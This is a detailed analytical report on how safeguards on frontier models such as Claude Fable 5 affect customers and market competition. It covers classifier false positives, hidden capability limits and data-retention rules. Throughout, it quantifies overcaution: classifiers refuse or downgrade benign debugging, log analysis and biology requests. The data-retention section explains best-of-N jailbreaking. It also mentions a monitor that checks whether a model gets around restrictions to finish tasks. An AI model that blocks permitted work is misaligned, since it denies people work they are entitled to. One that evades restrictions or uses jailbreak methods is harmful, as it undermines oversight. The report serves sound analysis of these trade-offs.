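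Some customers already work this way. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, runs GLM-5.2 on a local server and told The Business Times that it equals Claude on about 70% of his daily work. Harpreet Arora, who leads work on agent infrastructure at Vercel, said customers had begun to send tasks that don't need the best model to the cheapest one that is good enough (CNBC, cited in 一色, 2026, *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*). Large companies are also trying to spend less. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped AI use or steered employees to cheaper models. A cheaper model can also be a smaller closed one.

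Application makers can decide which model is good enough for their users without the users noticing. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer found the Kimi name in Cursor's API traffic within a day. Cursor disclosed the origin of the next version, Composer 2.5, from the start and priced it at a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. A programmer who picks it may just want a cheap coding assistant and have no opinion about open weights or safeguards.

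### Where customers go when they leave a model

Economists measure substitution with the cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in use of one product when the price of another rises by 1%. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University student paper, estimated it using data on 53 models over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026.

The price of an individual model hardly ever changed, which left almost nothing to measure. Lisk therefore combined each developer's models into up to three products (flagship, balanced and value), whose average prices did change. The estimates come from a nested logit, a model of choice in which customers can switch more readily within a group than between groups. Here the groups were open and proprietary models:

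ln(s) − ln(s₀) = α ln(p) + σ ln(g) + other factors

In this equation, s is a product's share of the market, s₀ is the share of demand met outside OpenRouter, p is the product's price and g is its share within its group. The number α measures sensitivity to price, and σ measures how separate the groups are, from 0 if the division makes no difference to nearly 1 if customers almost never switch between groups. Price and popularity influence each other, so Lisk used the number and quality of competing products to isolate the effect of price.

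The estimate of σ was 0.78. Among the ten largest products, a 10% price rise for one product increased the use of another product in the same group by an average of 1.3%, but increased the use of a product in the other group by less than 0.1%. Substitution within groups was about 15 times as strong as substitution between groups, with a 95% range of 10 to 49 times.

Lisk's estimates are evidence against Premise 6, that customers who leave closed models because of safeguards go to open-weight ones. They suggest that a customer leaving Claude is much more likely to choose GPT or Gemini than an open-weight model. But the data end before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the models that later won a meaningful share of spending. Open models were also mostly cheap, so the division Lisk found between open and closed models may partly be between cheap and expensive ones. And customers might switch differently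 when a classifier blocks their questions than when their bill goes up, because a competing closed provider may block the same questions.

Demirer and colleagues compared daily use of existing models for about 20 days before and after each new model's launch. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. When they launched, Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both fast and cheap, gained a great deal of use without any visible loss to other leading models.

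A cheap model can therefore grow without taking sales from other providers, by attracting work that nobody had given to an AI model before. But the method would miss customers who took several months to switch, and it cannot separate the effect of a launch from that of other events in the same weeks, such as Grok Code Fast 1 being free in a popular coding app. Cheap models can also take existing work, as Google's loss of traffic to DeepSeek in July 2026 shows.

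The same study estimated how customers respond to price when quality is held constant. It used open-weight models because many hosts sell identical copies of them. A host that raised its price by 10% served about 11% fewer tokens. Closed models don't allow this comparison because their few sellers charge the same price. Anthropic therefore cannot use the figure to predict how many customers it would lose by raising its prices.

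### Firms that use several models

When a provider's model blocks a question, the provider may lose one task or the whole account, depending on how the customer divides its work. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary study of OpenRouter, found that apps commonly used several models at once. Demirer, Fradkin and their colleagues then found that among firms with accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms using more than one model still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, which the economists interpret as experimentation with the others.

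Azure's customers are probably more typical of established companies than OpenRouter's are, but Azure offered fewer models in that period and did not offer Claude. By contrast, large teams on Vercel's gateway were dividing their work among dozens of models by October 2026. The two groups may always have behaved differently, or companies may have learned to divide their work in the intervening year.

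L depends on whether customers divide their work by task or prefer a single provider. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on Claude, including $500 on security questions that the classifiers often block. If it divides work by task, it moves only those questions to GLM-5.3, and Anthropic loses $500 a month. If it prefers a single provider, the blocks could push it to move everything, and Anthropic would lose the full $10,000. But that preference could also protect Anthropic, because the company might tolerate the blocks to keep using Claude for the other $9,500 of work.

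Some customers do move their whole account, as Lindy did, but Lindy's chief executive said the benefit was lower costs, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

### Selling restricted and full versions of one product

Companies often sell a product in several versions at different prices. In their 1996 paper *Damaged Goods*, the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee studied manufacturers that make the cheaper version by deliberately reducing the quality of a finished product. IBM sold a low-cost laser printer that was the same as its standard one except for an added chip that halved its printing speed. Intel sold a version of its 486 processor with the mathematics unit disabled.

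A small example shows why this can pay. A security firm values the full version of a model at $100 a month and a web designer values it at $40. Serving them costs nothing. If the provider sells only the full version, it earns most by charging $100 and losing the designer. Now it adds a restricted version, worth $50 to the security firm and $35 to the designer, and charges $35 for it. The security firm could gain $15 by buying the restricted version, so the provider has to cut the full version to $85 to keep it from doing so:

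revenue with one version = $100

revenue with two versions = $85 + $35 = $120

The provider earns $20 more, the security firm saves $15, and the designer gets a product that was previously too expensive. Deneckere and McAfee showed that damaging a product can leave every party at least as well off as before. Doing so works only if the damage matters more to the customers who would pay the most.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resemble this arrangement in that they are the same underlying model, and Fable's restrictions matter little to a web designer but a great deal to a security firm. The restrictions could therefore separate customers by willingness to pay, even though Anthropic introduced them to prevent misuse. A company that applies for Mythos also reveals that it needs the restricted capabilities, which would help Anthropic negotiate a price.

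But IBM would sell the fast printer to anyone who paid for it, whereas Anthropic vets its customers, so a firm willing to pay $85 may be unable to buy the full version. Selling two versions also raises revenue only if their prices differ. Anthropic's efforts to reduce false positives fit the aim of preventing misuse better than that of raising prices, because a seller trying to push professionals towards the full version would want the restrictions to inconvenience them.

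Competition from open-weight models makes vetting more expensive for the provider. Suppose the security firm can also run an open-weight model that is worth $45 to it and costs $5, a gain of $40. If Anthropic approves the firm for the full version, it can charge up to $60 without losing the firm. If Anthropic turns the firm down, the restricted version offers a gain of only $15, so the firm takes the open-weight model and Anthropic earns nothing. The safeguard then costs Anthropic $60 a month, which a quick approval would avoid. A self-employed consultant with a few basic questions might never apply, because the paperwork could be more trouble than the full version is worth to them.

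### The luxury forecast

Some forecasters expect closed providers to lose most routine work and survive on the hardest tasks. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares this outcome to the luxury car market. Closed models would remain the best and could remain profitable, but a minority of customers would have to pay for their development. Open-weight models would handle routine coding, drafting and searching at prices closed models could not match.

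The forecast starts from training costs. Matsuoka assumes that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of each unit of computing falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if memory chips stay scarce. A run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 would then cost this much in 2030:

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18 billion to $19 billion

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)⁴ ≈ $38 billion

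Over the same period, the cost of reproducing the previous generation's abilities would fall from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. That figure covers further training of an existing open-weight model, including training on other models' answers, but not the cost of the original model. The forecast therefore depends on someone continuing to pay for large models and publish them. Moonshot's huge Kimi K3 was far more than an inexpensive adaptation of last year's technology.

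Matsuoka considers it plausible that 10% to 20% of tokens will go to premium models. This sounds like a small business, but the share of revenue would be much larger. In one of the paper's two pricing cases, a premium token costs seven times as much as an ordinary one. If s is the premium share of tokens, then:

premium share of revenue = 7s ÷ (7s + 1 − s)

Closed providers would then earn 44% of revenue with a 10% share of tokens and 64% with a 20% share. They could therefore lose most of the tokens and still earn most of the revenue, as they did on Vercel's gateway in September. Whether that revenue would cover $18 billion training runs depends on the size of the whole market.

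It also depends on whether premium prices hold when ordinary ones fall. In Matsuoka's second case they do, because customers have contracts, compliance requirements and high switching costs. If memory stays scarce, data centres equipped in 2028 and 2029 would then need only 10% to 17% of their tokens to be premium to break even. If premium prices also fall, they would need 21% to 38%, which is above the range Matsuoka considers plausible. Du attributes steady flagship prices to models that reason at length, which sold at an average premium of 31.5-fold. This supports the case for stable premium prices, but Anthropic's autumn price cuts to Opus and Fable count against it.

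Matsuoka outlines five scenarios for the industry, giving a 25% chance to a crash in which models become interchangeable and a 20% chance to cheaper AI creating enough new demand to absorb the extra capacity. These probabilities are one expert's judgments and were not calculated from data.

The main objection to the luxury forecast is that demand for hard tasks grows as models improve. Nobody paid for week-long autonomous software projects when no model could complete one. Aubakirova and Midha argue that the first model to solve a valuable problem keeps the customers who had that problem. About 40% of the early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later users. If each new generation solves another set of problems, the premium segment will keep gaining new tasks even as older ones move to cheap models.

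Customers chose better models as they became available. The token-weighted median score of the models used on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms use falling prices to upgrade, in a later version of their study quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Multi-step work also grew quickly. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 21.5% in December 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026).

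Neither trend proves that more customers need the best model. The best models improved in 2025 too, yet at the end of the year 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best scored over 0.7. Many agents use cheap models, so the growth of agents could enlarge the mass market faster than the premium one.

Early sales of Fable 5 also suggest that the market for the best model is small. Tunguz reports in *Model Release Exhaustion* that, a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of its spending among Ramp's customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a lower list price, accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. The comparison is an imperfect test of demand for the best model because Fable had been offline for part of that month, and its classifiers and data retention may have put some buyers off.

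Matsuoka argues that a closed provider must either defend its premium prices or accept thin margins in the mass market. Taboga leaves open the possibility that the American companies could earn more from their tools, distribution and customer relationships. Competition has so far fallen mainly on the model, which is one part of what they sell. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek, so those extras would have to be worth a lot.

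If closed providers come to depend on premium work, safeguards will affect a larger share of their revenue. Matsuoka's examples of such work include new science and engineering, which overlap with the biology research that Fable restricts. A provider that has already lost routine work such as email summaries to open-weight models has less other revenue to offset the loss of a research laboratory that leaves because of a classifier.

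## What refusals and downgrades cost a customer

Premise 4, that safeguards lower the value of closed models to some paying customers, is the only one of the six that Anthropic has more or less conceded. In a statement about access to Fable 5, Anthropic said many users had complained that its safeguards were too broad. It is harder to tell how much value those users lost, and whether they lost enough to change what they bought.

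### How Fable 5 handles a flagged request

Fable's classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's answers. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and help with building frontier AI models. What happens after they flag something depends on how the customer accessed the model.

In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 was automatic. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged API request failed by default, and the customer's software received a refusal with a code for the reason. Developers could switch on automatic fallback or write their own code to try another model. Anthropic's argument that a fallback is much better than a refusal therefore applied to API customers only if they had set one up. A company without a fallback could find in the morning that an overnight job had stopped.

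Many security tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, other malware | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block until it can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
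| Benign | debugging, log analysis, installing patches | allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic blocked part of the low-risk category on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, meaning that the classifier also flags requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some false positives therefore result from a setting that Anthropic can change, and others are errors.

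The classifiers seem to cause most refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic found that the model very rarely refused such requests on topics like users' wellbeing and political bias, where it relies on its own training to decide what to refuse.

### What a legitimate user loses

The most obvious cost is a worse answer. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The underlying model was thus 5.3 points better than Opus, and the safeguards removed 3.7 points of that lead. If the whole difference came from the flagged attempts, each of them was about 18 percentage points less likely to succeed:

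3.7 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 18

The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* pointed out that Fable cost twice as much per token as Opus. A customer whose work resembled this test would therefore have paid double for an improvement of 1.6 points. The test has only 89 tasks, each attempted five times, so chance may account for part of these small differences.

The safeguards hardly affected other programming work. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80%, compared with 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. But Anthropic published no separate Fable result for ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can recreate a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. How useful the model is to a software company could therefore depend heavily on the company's programming tasks.

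Interruptions matter most in long jobs, which are the jobs Anthropic wanted customers to give Fable. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, recommended the model for customers' most challenging work, including projects that might run overnight, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, and that an agent makes 200 requests in a night. The chance of at least one interruption is then:

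1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

In the Terminal-Bench runs, once a classifier flagged an attempt, Opus handled the rest of it. A single false positive early in an overnight job could therefore downgrade almost all of the work.

Customers also had trouble predicting what the classifiers would flag, partly because Anthropic kept changing them. Anthropic added an additional cybersecurity classifier when Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, after the government lifted its order. It warned that this classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

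Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an outside measure of the effect. Mercor ran its own benchmarks of professional work on Fable in June and again after the relaunch. The software engineering score fell by roughly ten points to 54.8%, which cut Fable's lead over Opus 4.8 from about 20 points to 9.5. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score for connecting software systems fell by only two points, and the score on a separate test of professional-services work went from 43.6% to 43.3%.

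Mercor inferred the cause from the timing and pattern of the scores, and did not report how often the classifiers intervened. The inference is reasonable, because scores fell on the kind of work Anthropic had said would suffer. Anthropic lists debugging and log analysis as benign uses, so most of these blocks were probably false positives. A customer that signed up for Fable based on tests in June would have had a noticeably weaker debugging tool in July at the same price.

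Some security staff had run into the problem earlier. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, told the trade publication CSO that Fable had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic also classes incident response as benign.

### The limits that users could not see

Lee knew that he was getting a weaker model, but Anthropic at first planned not to tell users when it limited Fable's help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. According to the 319-page system card published with Fable on 9 June, Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of its answers by altering the prompt or adjusting the model, without notifying the user. Anthropic has since replaced this wording, but Willison preserved the original.

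Anthropic gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, and it thought its terms of service would not stop the people most willing to break them. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, reacted angrily within hours (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert said he was appalled that a company could secretly take away access to a model he used for his work. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist,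 feared for medical research that depends on machine learning.

Anthropic backed down the next day. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to the developer notice quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like requests in the other restricted areas. Anthropic corrected the system card on 11 June.

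The policy affected only an estimated 0.03% of requests, but these came from about 0.1% of organisations, which implies a heavy burden on a few customers. If those organisations used Fable as much as the average customer, around 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They were probably heavier users than average, which would make the share smaller, though still far above 0.03%.

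Secrecy also harmed people whom the limits never touched. A machine-learning team might receive 10,000 answers a month, of which three are weak because of the safeguard and 300 are weak for ordinary reasons. If a notice marks the three, the team knows to redo them with another model. Otherwise it can't tell which weak answers the safeguard caused, and it may start to doubt the model for all its AI work.

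Making the limits visible also had a drawback. People attempting misuse can learn from a notice that they triggered a check, so a visible safeguard may need a wider safety margin than a hidden one. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. Most customers would probably still prefer a visible downgrade because they can plan around it.

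The episode is good evidence that hidden degradation damages trust, but poor evidence of lost sales. The critics were prominent researchers commenting on social media within a day of the launch, and one of them, Lambert, works on open models. Nobody reported how many of them cancelled anything.

### Why the 5% average misleads

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions with a fallback is an average over all users, and few users are average. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that security work makes up 4% of sessions, that the classifiers flag 80% of those, and that they flag 5% of sessions overall:

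flagged security sessions: 4% × 80% = 3.2% of all sessions

flagged sessions of every other kind: 5% − 3.2% = 1.8% of all sessions

rate for everyone else: 1.8 ÷ 96 ≈ 1.9%

The security group accounts for 3.2 of the 5 percentage points. A security firm would trigger the classifiers in four out of five sessions and other customers in about one out of fifty, so the headline figure would not describe either group's experience.

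Biology was affected most, because the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The early release was clearly better for a novelist or an accountant, who got Fable sooner and lost almost nothing. A biologist got a model that passed most biology questions to Opus, which was already on sale for half the price.

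Counting sessions is misleading in two more ways. A single question about a recipe and an agent's overnight run may each count as one session, although interrupting the overnight run does the customer far more harm. The fallback rate can also drop without any improvement in the classifiers, because a toxicologist who has met the fallback ten times will stop asking Fable about toxicology.

Nor is the 5% a false-positive rate. It includes every flagged session, harmful or not, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard flags. Even so, most flagged users are likely to be innocent, simply because most users are. Imagine 100,000 sessions of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier that catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 4% of the rest:

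malicious sessions flagged: 100 × 99% = 99

harmless sessions flagged: 99,900 × 4% = 3,996

The classifier flags 4.1% of all sessions, in line with Anthropic's statistic, and about 98% of the flagged sessions belong to legitimate users. These numbers are invented too, but the result would be similar for any reasonably accurate classifier used to detect something rare. If Anthropic can train the classifier to tell legitimate users from malicious ones, it can greatly reduce the burden on the legitimate users without becoming much more lenient towards the malicious ones.

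### When a customer stays

A customer who loses something to a safeguard does not necessarily leave. A simple rule compares what each model is worth after all its costs. The customer stays with the closed model if:

closed value − loss on affected tasks − closed price − compliance burden > open value − open price − hosting cost − switching cost

The loss on affected tasks is the number of flagged tasks multiplied by the average loss on each. The compliance burden is the effort of meeting the provider's conditions, such as Fable's 30-day data retention.

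Two hypothetical firms, one general and one in security, each give a model 1,000 tasks a month. A task is worth $100 when Fable does it and $80 when an open-weight model does. Classifiers flag 2% of the general firm's tasks and 80% of the security firm's. Each flagged task loses the firm $50, half because the fallback answer is worse and half in staff time spent noticing and dealing with the interruption. The bill for Fable is $20,000, based on its launch price for a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. The other figures are invented, and the cost of switching is spread over a year.

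| Monthly amounts | General firm | Security firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Fable's work | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss on flagged tasks | −$1,000 | −$40,000 |
| Price | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Compliance burden | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| **Net value of Fable** | **$78,000** | **$39,000** |
| Value of the open-weight model's work | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Price | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Hosting | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
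| Switching | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| **Net value of the open-weight model** | **$70,000** | **$70,000** |

The general firm stays with Fable and the security firm leaves. Without the classifiers, both would have stayed, because Fable would have been worth $9,000 a month more to each of them than the open-weight model. A safeguard changes the decision only if it costs the customer more than that margin, which in this example happens once the classifiers flag more than 18% of tasks. Below that level, the customer may complain regularly but keep paying, in which case Premise 4 would be true of that customer but Anthropic would lose no revenue.

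The margin shrinks as open-weight models improve. If the open-weight model's work were worth $85 a task instead of $80, the margin would be $4,000 and the threshold 8%. The same classifiers would then drive away customers who had put up with them before.

For a real security firm, $80 a task is probably too high a value for the open-weight model's work, since open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in most fields. At $70 a task, the model's net value falls to $60,000. That is still better than Fable's $39,000, but the firm could also buy Opus 4.8 directly. If Opus's work is worth $75 a task, the bill is $10,000 and the retention rule doesn't apply, the net value is $65,000. The true figure would be a little lower, because Opus has its own cybersecurity safeguards, though they are looser than Fable's. If the firm switches to Opus, Anthropic loses half the bill instead of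 all of it.

The rule treats all of a firm's work as a single purchase, though a firm that splits its work among several models would apply it separately to each kind of task. It also assumes that buyers know the figures it requires, but most would have to guess how often a classifier will interrupt them.

### The revisions of August and September

Anthropic began to loosen the classifiers within two months of the relaunch. On 7 August it announced an update to the biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. With advice from outside experts, it had rewritten the rules for which content to restrict, then retrained the classifier on the new rules. News reports often date this improvement to 1 September, because Anthropic repeated the figure when it launched Fable 5.1 that day.

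The 85% drop in interruptions mainly helped people with everyday questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the figure applies to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A patient could now ask Fable about lab results, and a student could ask about cell division. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A drug company could therefore see almost no change.

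By August, however, the fallback model for biology was the stronger Opus 5. Researchers therefore lost less on each flagged task, even if the classifier flagged them as often as before.

In cybersecurity, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic also made the classifier more precise, but did not say in its announcement how much each change contributed. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus.

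For the security firm in the example, a 60% reduction would lower the share of flagged tasks from 80% to 32%. Fable's net value would rise to $63,000. That is less than the open-weight model's $70,000, but more than the $60,000 the open-weight model would be worth if it did security work less well. Fable 5.2 then cut blocks by about another 55% in early tests reported by Help Net Security. If the full reduction applied to this firm, the classifiers would flag 14% of its tasks and Fable would be worth $71,800, enough to win the firm back under either estimate of the open-weight model's value. A firm that mainly does penetration testing would have gained far less from either change.

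In September, the safeguards still measurably lowered performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Opus 5, at about half of Fable's base price, scored 52.3%. The safeguards thus cut Fable's lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5.

Anthropic made these changes partly to keep its customers happy. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards after customers raised concerns about how often the model refused. Its decision to spend researchers' time on this suggests it believed the classifiers had some commercial cost. But the same release also made Fable cheaper to run and relaxed the retention rule, so any customers it kept could have stayed for those reasons instead.

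There is little direct evidence that the classifiers changed what people bought. The best is Joseph Perla's remark to Axios about his routing company's users. Perla hears from customers who are thinking of switching, but he also earns money when they switch, and he named the interventions as only part of their reason, so price may also have mattered a lot. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway appears to have fallen sharply after the September changes, which would be surprising if false positives had been the main thing holding it back. But new models from competitors could have hidden a benefit from the changes, and the fall may partly reflect a change in what Vercel counts.

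### OpenAI's warning about Astra

A customer who left Fable for OpenAI in September might have had similar problems. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safety checks on its new model could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and that it expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. The warning covered defensive security, long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to security.

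Unlike Fable's classifiers, some of these checks monitor whether Astra itself is doing something its user did not authorise, such as getting around a restriction to finish a task. If OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. A mistaken flag therefore does the most harm to a business that runs unattended agents through the API, much as it did with Fable.

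OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of security requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, so two companies can send the same request and get different answers. A company that tests Astra through one account cannot be sure its results will hold for another.

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A customer can therefore get fewer refusals from the model but more interruptions from the systems around it. OpenAI did not say in its two announcements how often either happens in ordinary use, so a buyer choosing between Fable and Astra in September could not have compared their false-positive rates without testing both on its own work.

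## Data retention as a safeguard that customers resisted

Fable's classifiers mainly hinder people who work on security or biology, but Anthropic's decision to keep 30 days of traffic affected companies with confidential data, whatever they asked the model. Microsoft reportedly restricted its staff's use of Fable within a day, and less than three months later Anthropic began to exempt eligible customers. Nobody has published what the rule cost Anthropic, but the objections and some of the customers' responses are documented.

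### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Even with zero data retention, a provider can check each request automatically before discarding it. This can catch a request that is dangerous by itself but can miss an attack spread over many requests that look harmless separately. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or which security tools might detect it.

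Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of the variations, and each has an independent chance of getting through. An attacker who sends 300 of them will then probably succeed at least once:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

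A system that can compare requests would detect 300 near-copies of the same prompt. It could also detect a thief using a customer's stolen credentials. The thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time but differ from the account's usual pattern.

These arguments support keeping data for some time, but they don't show why the period should be 30 days. An attacker can send 300 prompts in an hour, while an espionage campaign can last for months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic never argued that detection requires exactly 30 days.

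The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required it to be kept. It also promised not to train models on the data.

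The rule changed nothing for consumers and businesses on standard terms, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected only organisations with zero data retention. It overrode their existing agreements and allowed no opt-out, even through a cloud reseller, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). But a company buying directly from Anthropic could allow retention in one workspace and keep its old terms in the others, so it could refuse Fable for confidential work and still use Claude.

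### Why regulated companies objected

Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets a new vendor store its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite its contracts with them. It also has to meet internal rules on how the vendor stores and audits sensitive material. Even a bank that trusted Anthropic might decide that a better model wasn't worth that much work.

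Human review was a separate problem because strict rules govern who may see some of the information in customers' prompts. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, a bank's may contain information that could move share prices, and a drug company's may contain safety reports about patients. The companies wanted their own trained and cleared staff to do any review.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and cites privacy rules including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR doesn't ban 30-day storage outright, so companies' own contracts and policies may often have been stricter.

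Some companies also feared that AI developers would learn from their intellectual property, even though the developers had promised not to train on it. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, thought the alarm was exaggerated. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, he compared it to early worries about cloud computing and argued that logging is a basic part of security.

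### From the June rule to the September retreat

The best-known reaction came from Microsoft, which both resells Claude and competes with Anthropic. On 10 June, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Fable 5 was missing from the list of models in Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Microsoft had already started selling Fable 5 to its customers. Reuters repeated the report the same day, adding that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the new terms. The accounts describe a restriction on Fable 5 during a legal review, and employees could still use every other Claude model.

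In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that its data retention policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Axios quoted it. OpenAI took the opposite course a week later, on 19 August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that the company would keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models, and previewed a way to look for misuse across several requests without letting OpenAI staff read them.

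Around the same time, Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its policy because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Levie called this a guess. Box manages documents for other businesses, so he had reason to know what they would accept, but he hadn't seen Anthropic's accounts.

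Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when it announced a replacement for the 30-day retention rule, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. In August, Anthropic had called the 30-day rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. That it was willing to suspend the rule for some customers before the replacement was ready suggests that it was very reluctant to keep them waiting, though it may also have considered established companies a low risk.

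OpenAI's offer probably sped up the change but did not start it. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months working on the design with Anthropic. More than 100 customers took part, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. They were large buyers who chose to participate, so they don't represent the whole market, but they are the kind of customer a provider most needs to keep.

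### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer now keeps the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic deletes its temporary copies once the transfer is complete.

Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the stored conversations for 15 minutes at a time, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm and the conversations' reference numbers but contains no prompts or answers. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* describes how the customer's security team looks up the conversations, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert,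 but its staff can't open the conversations.

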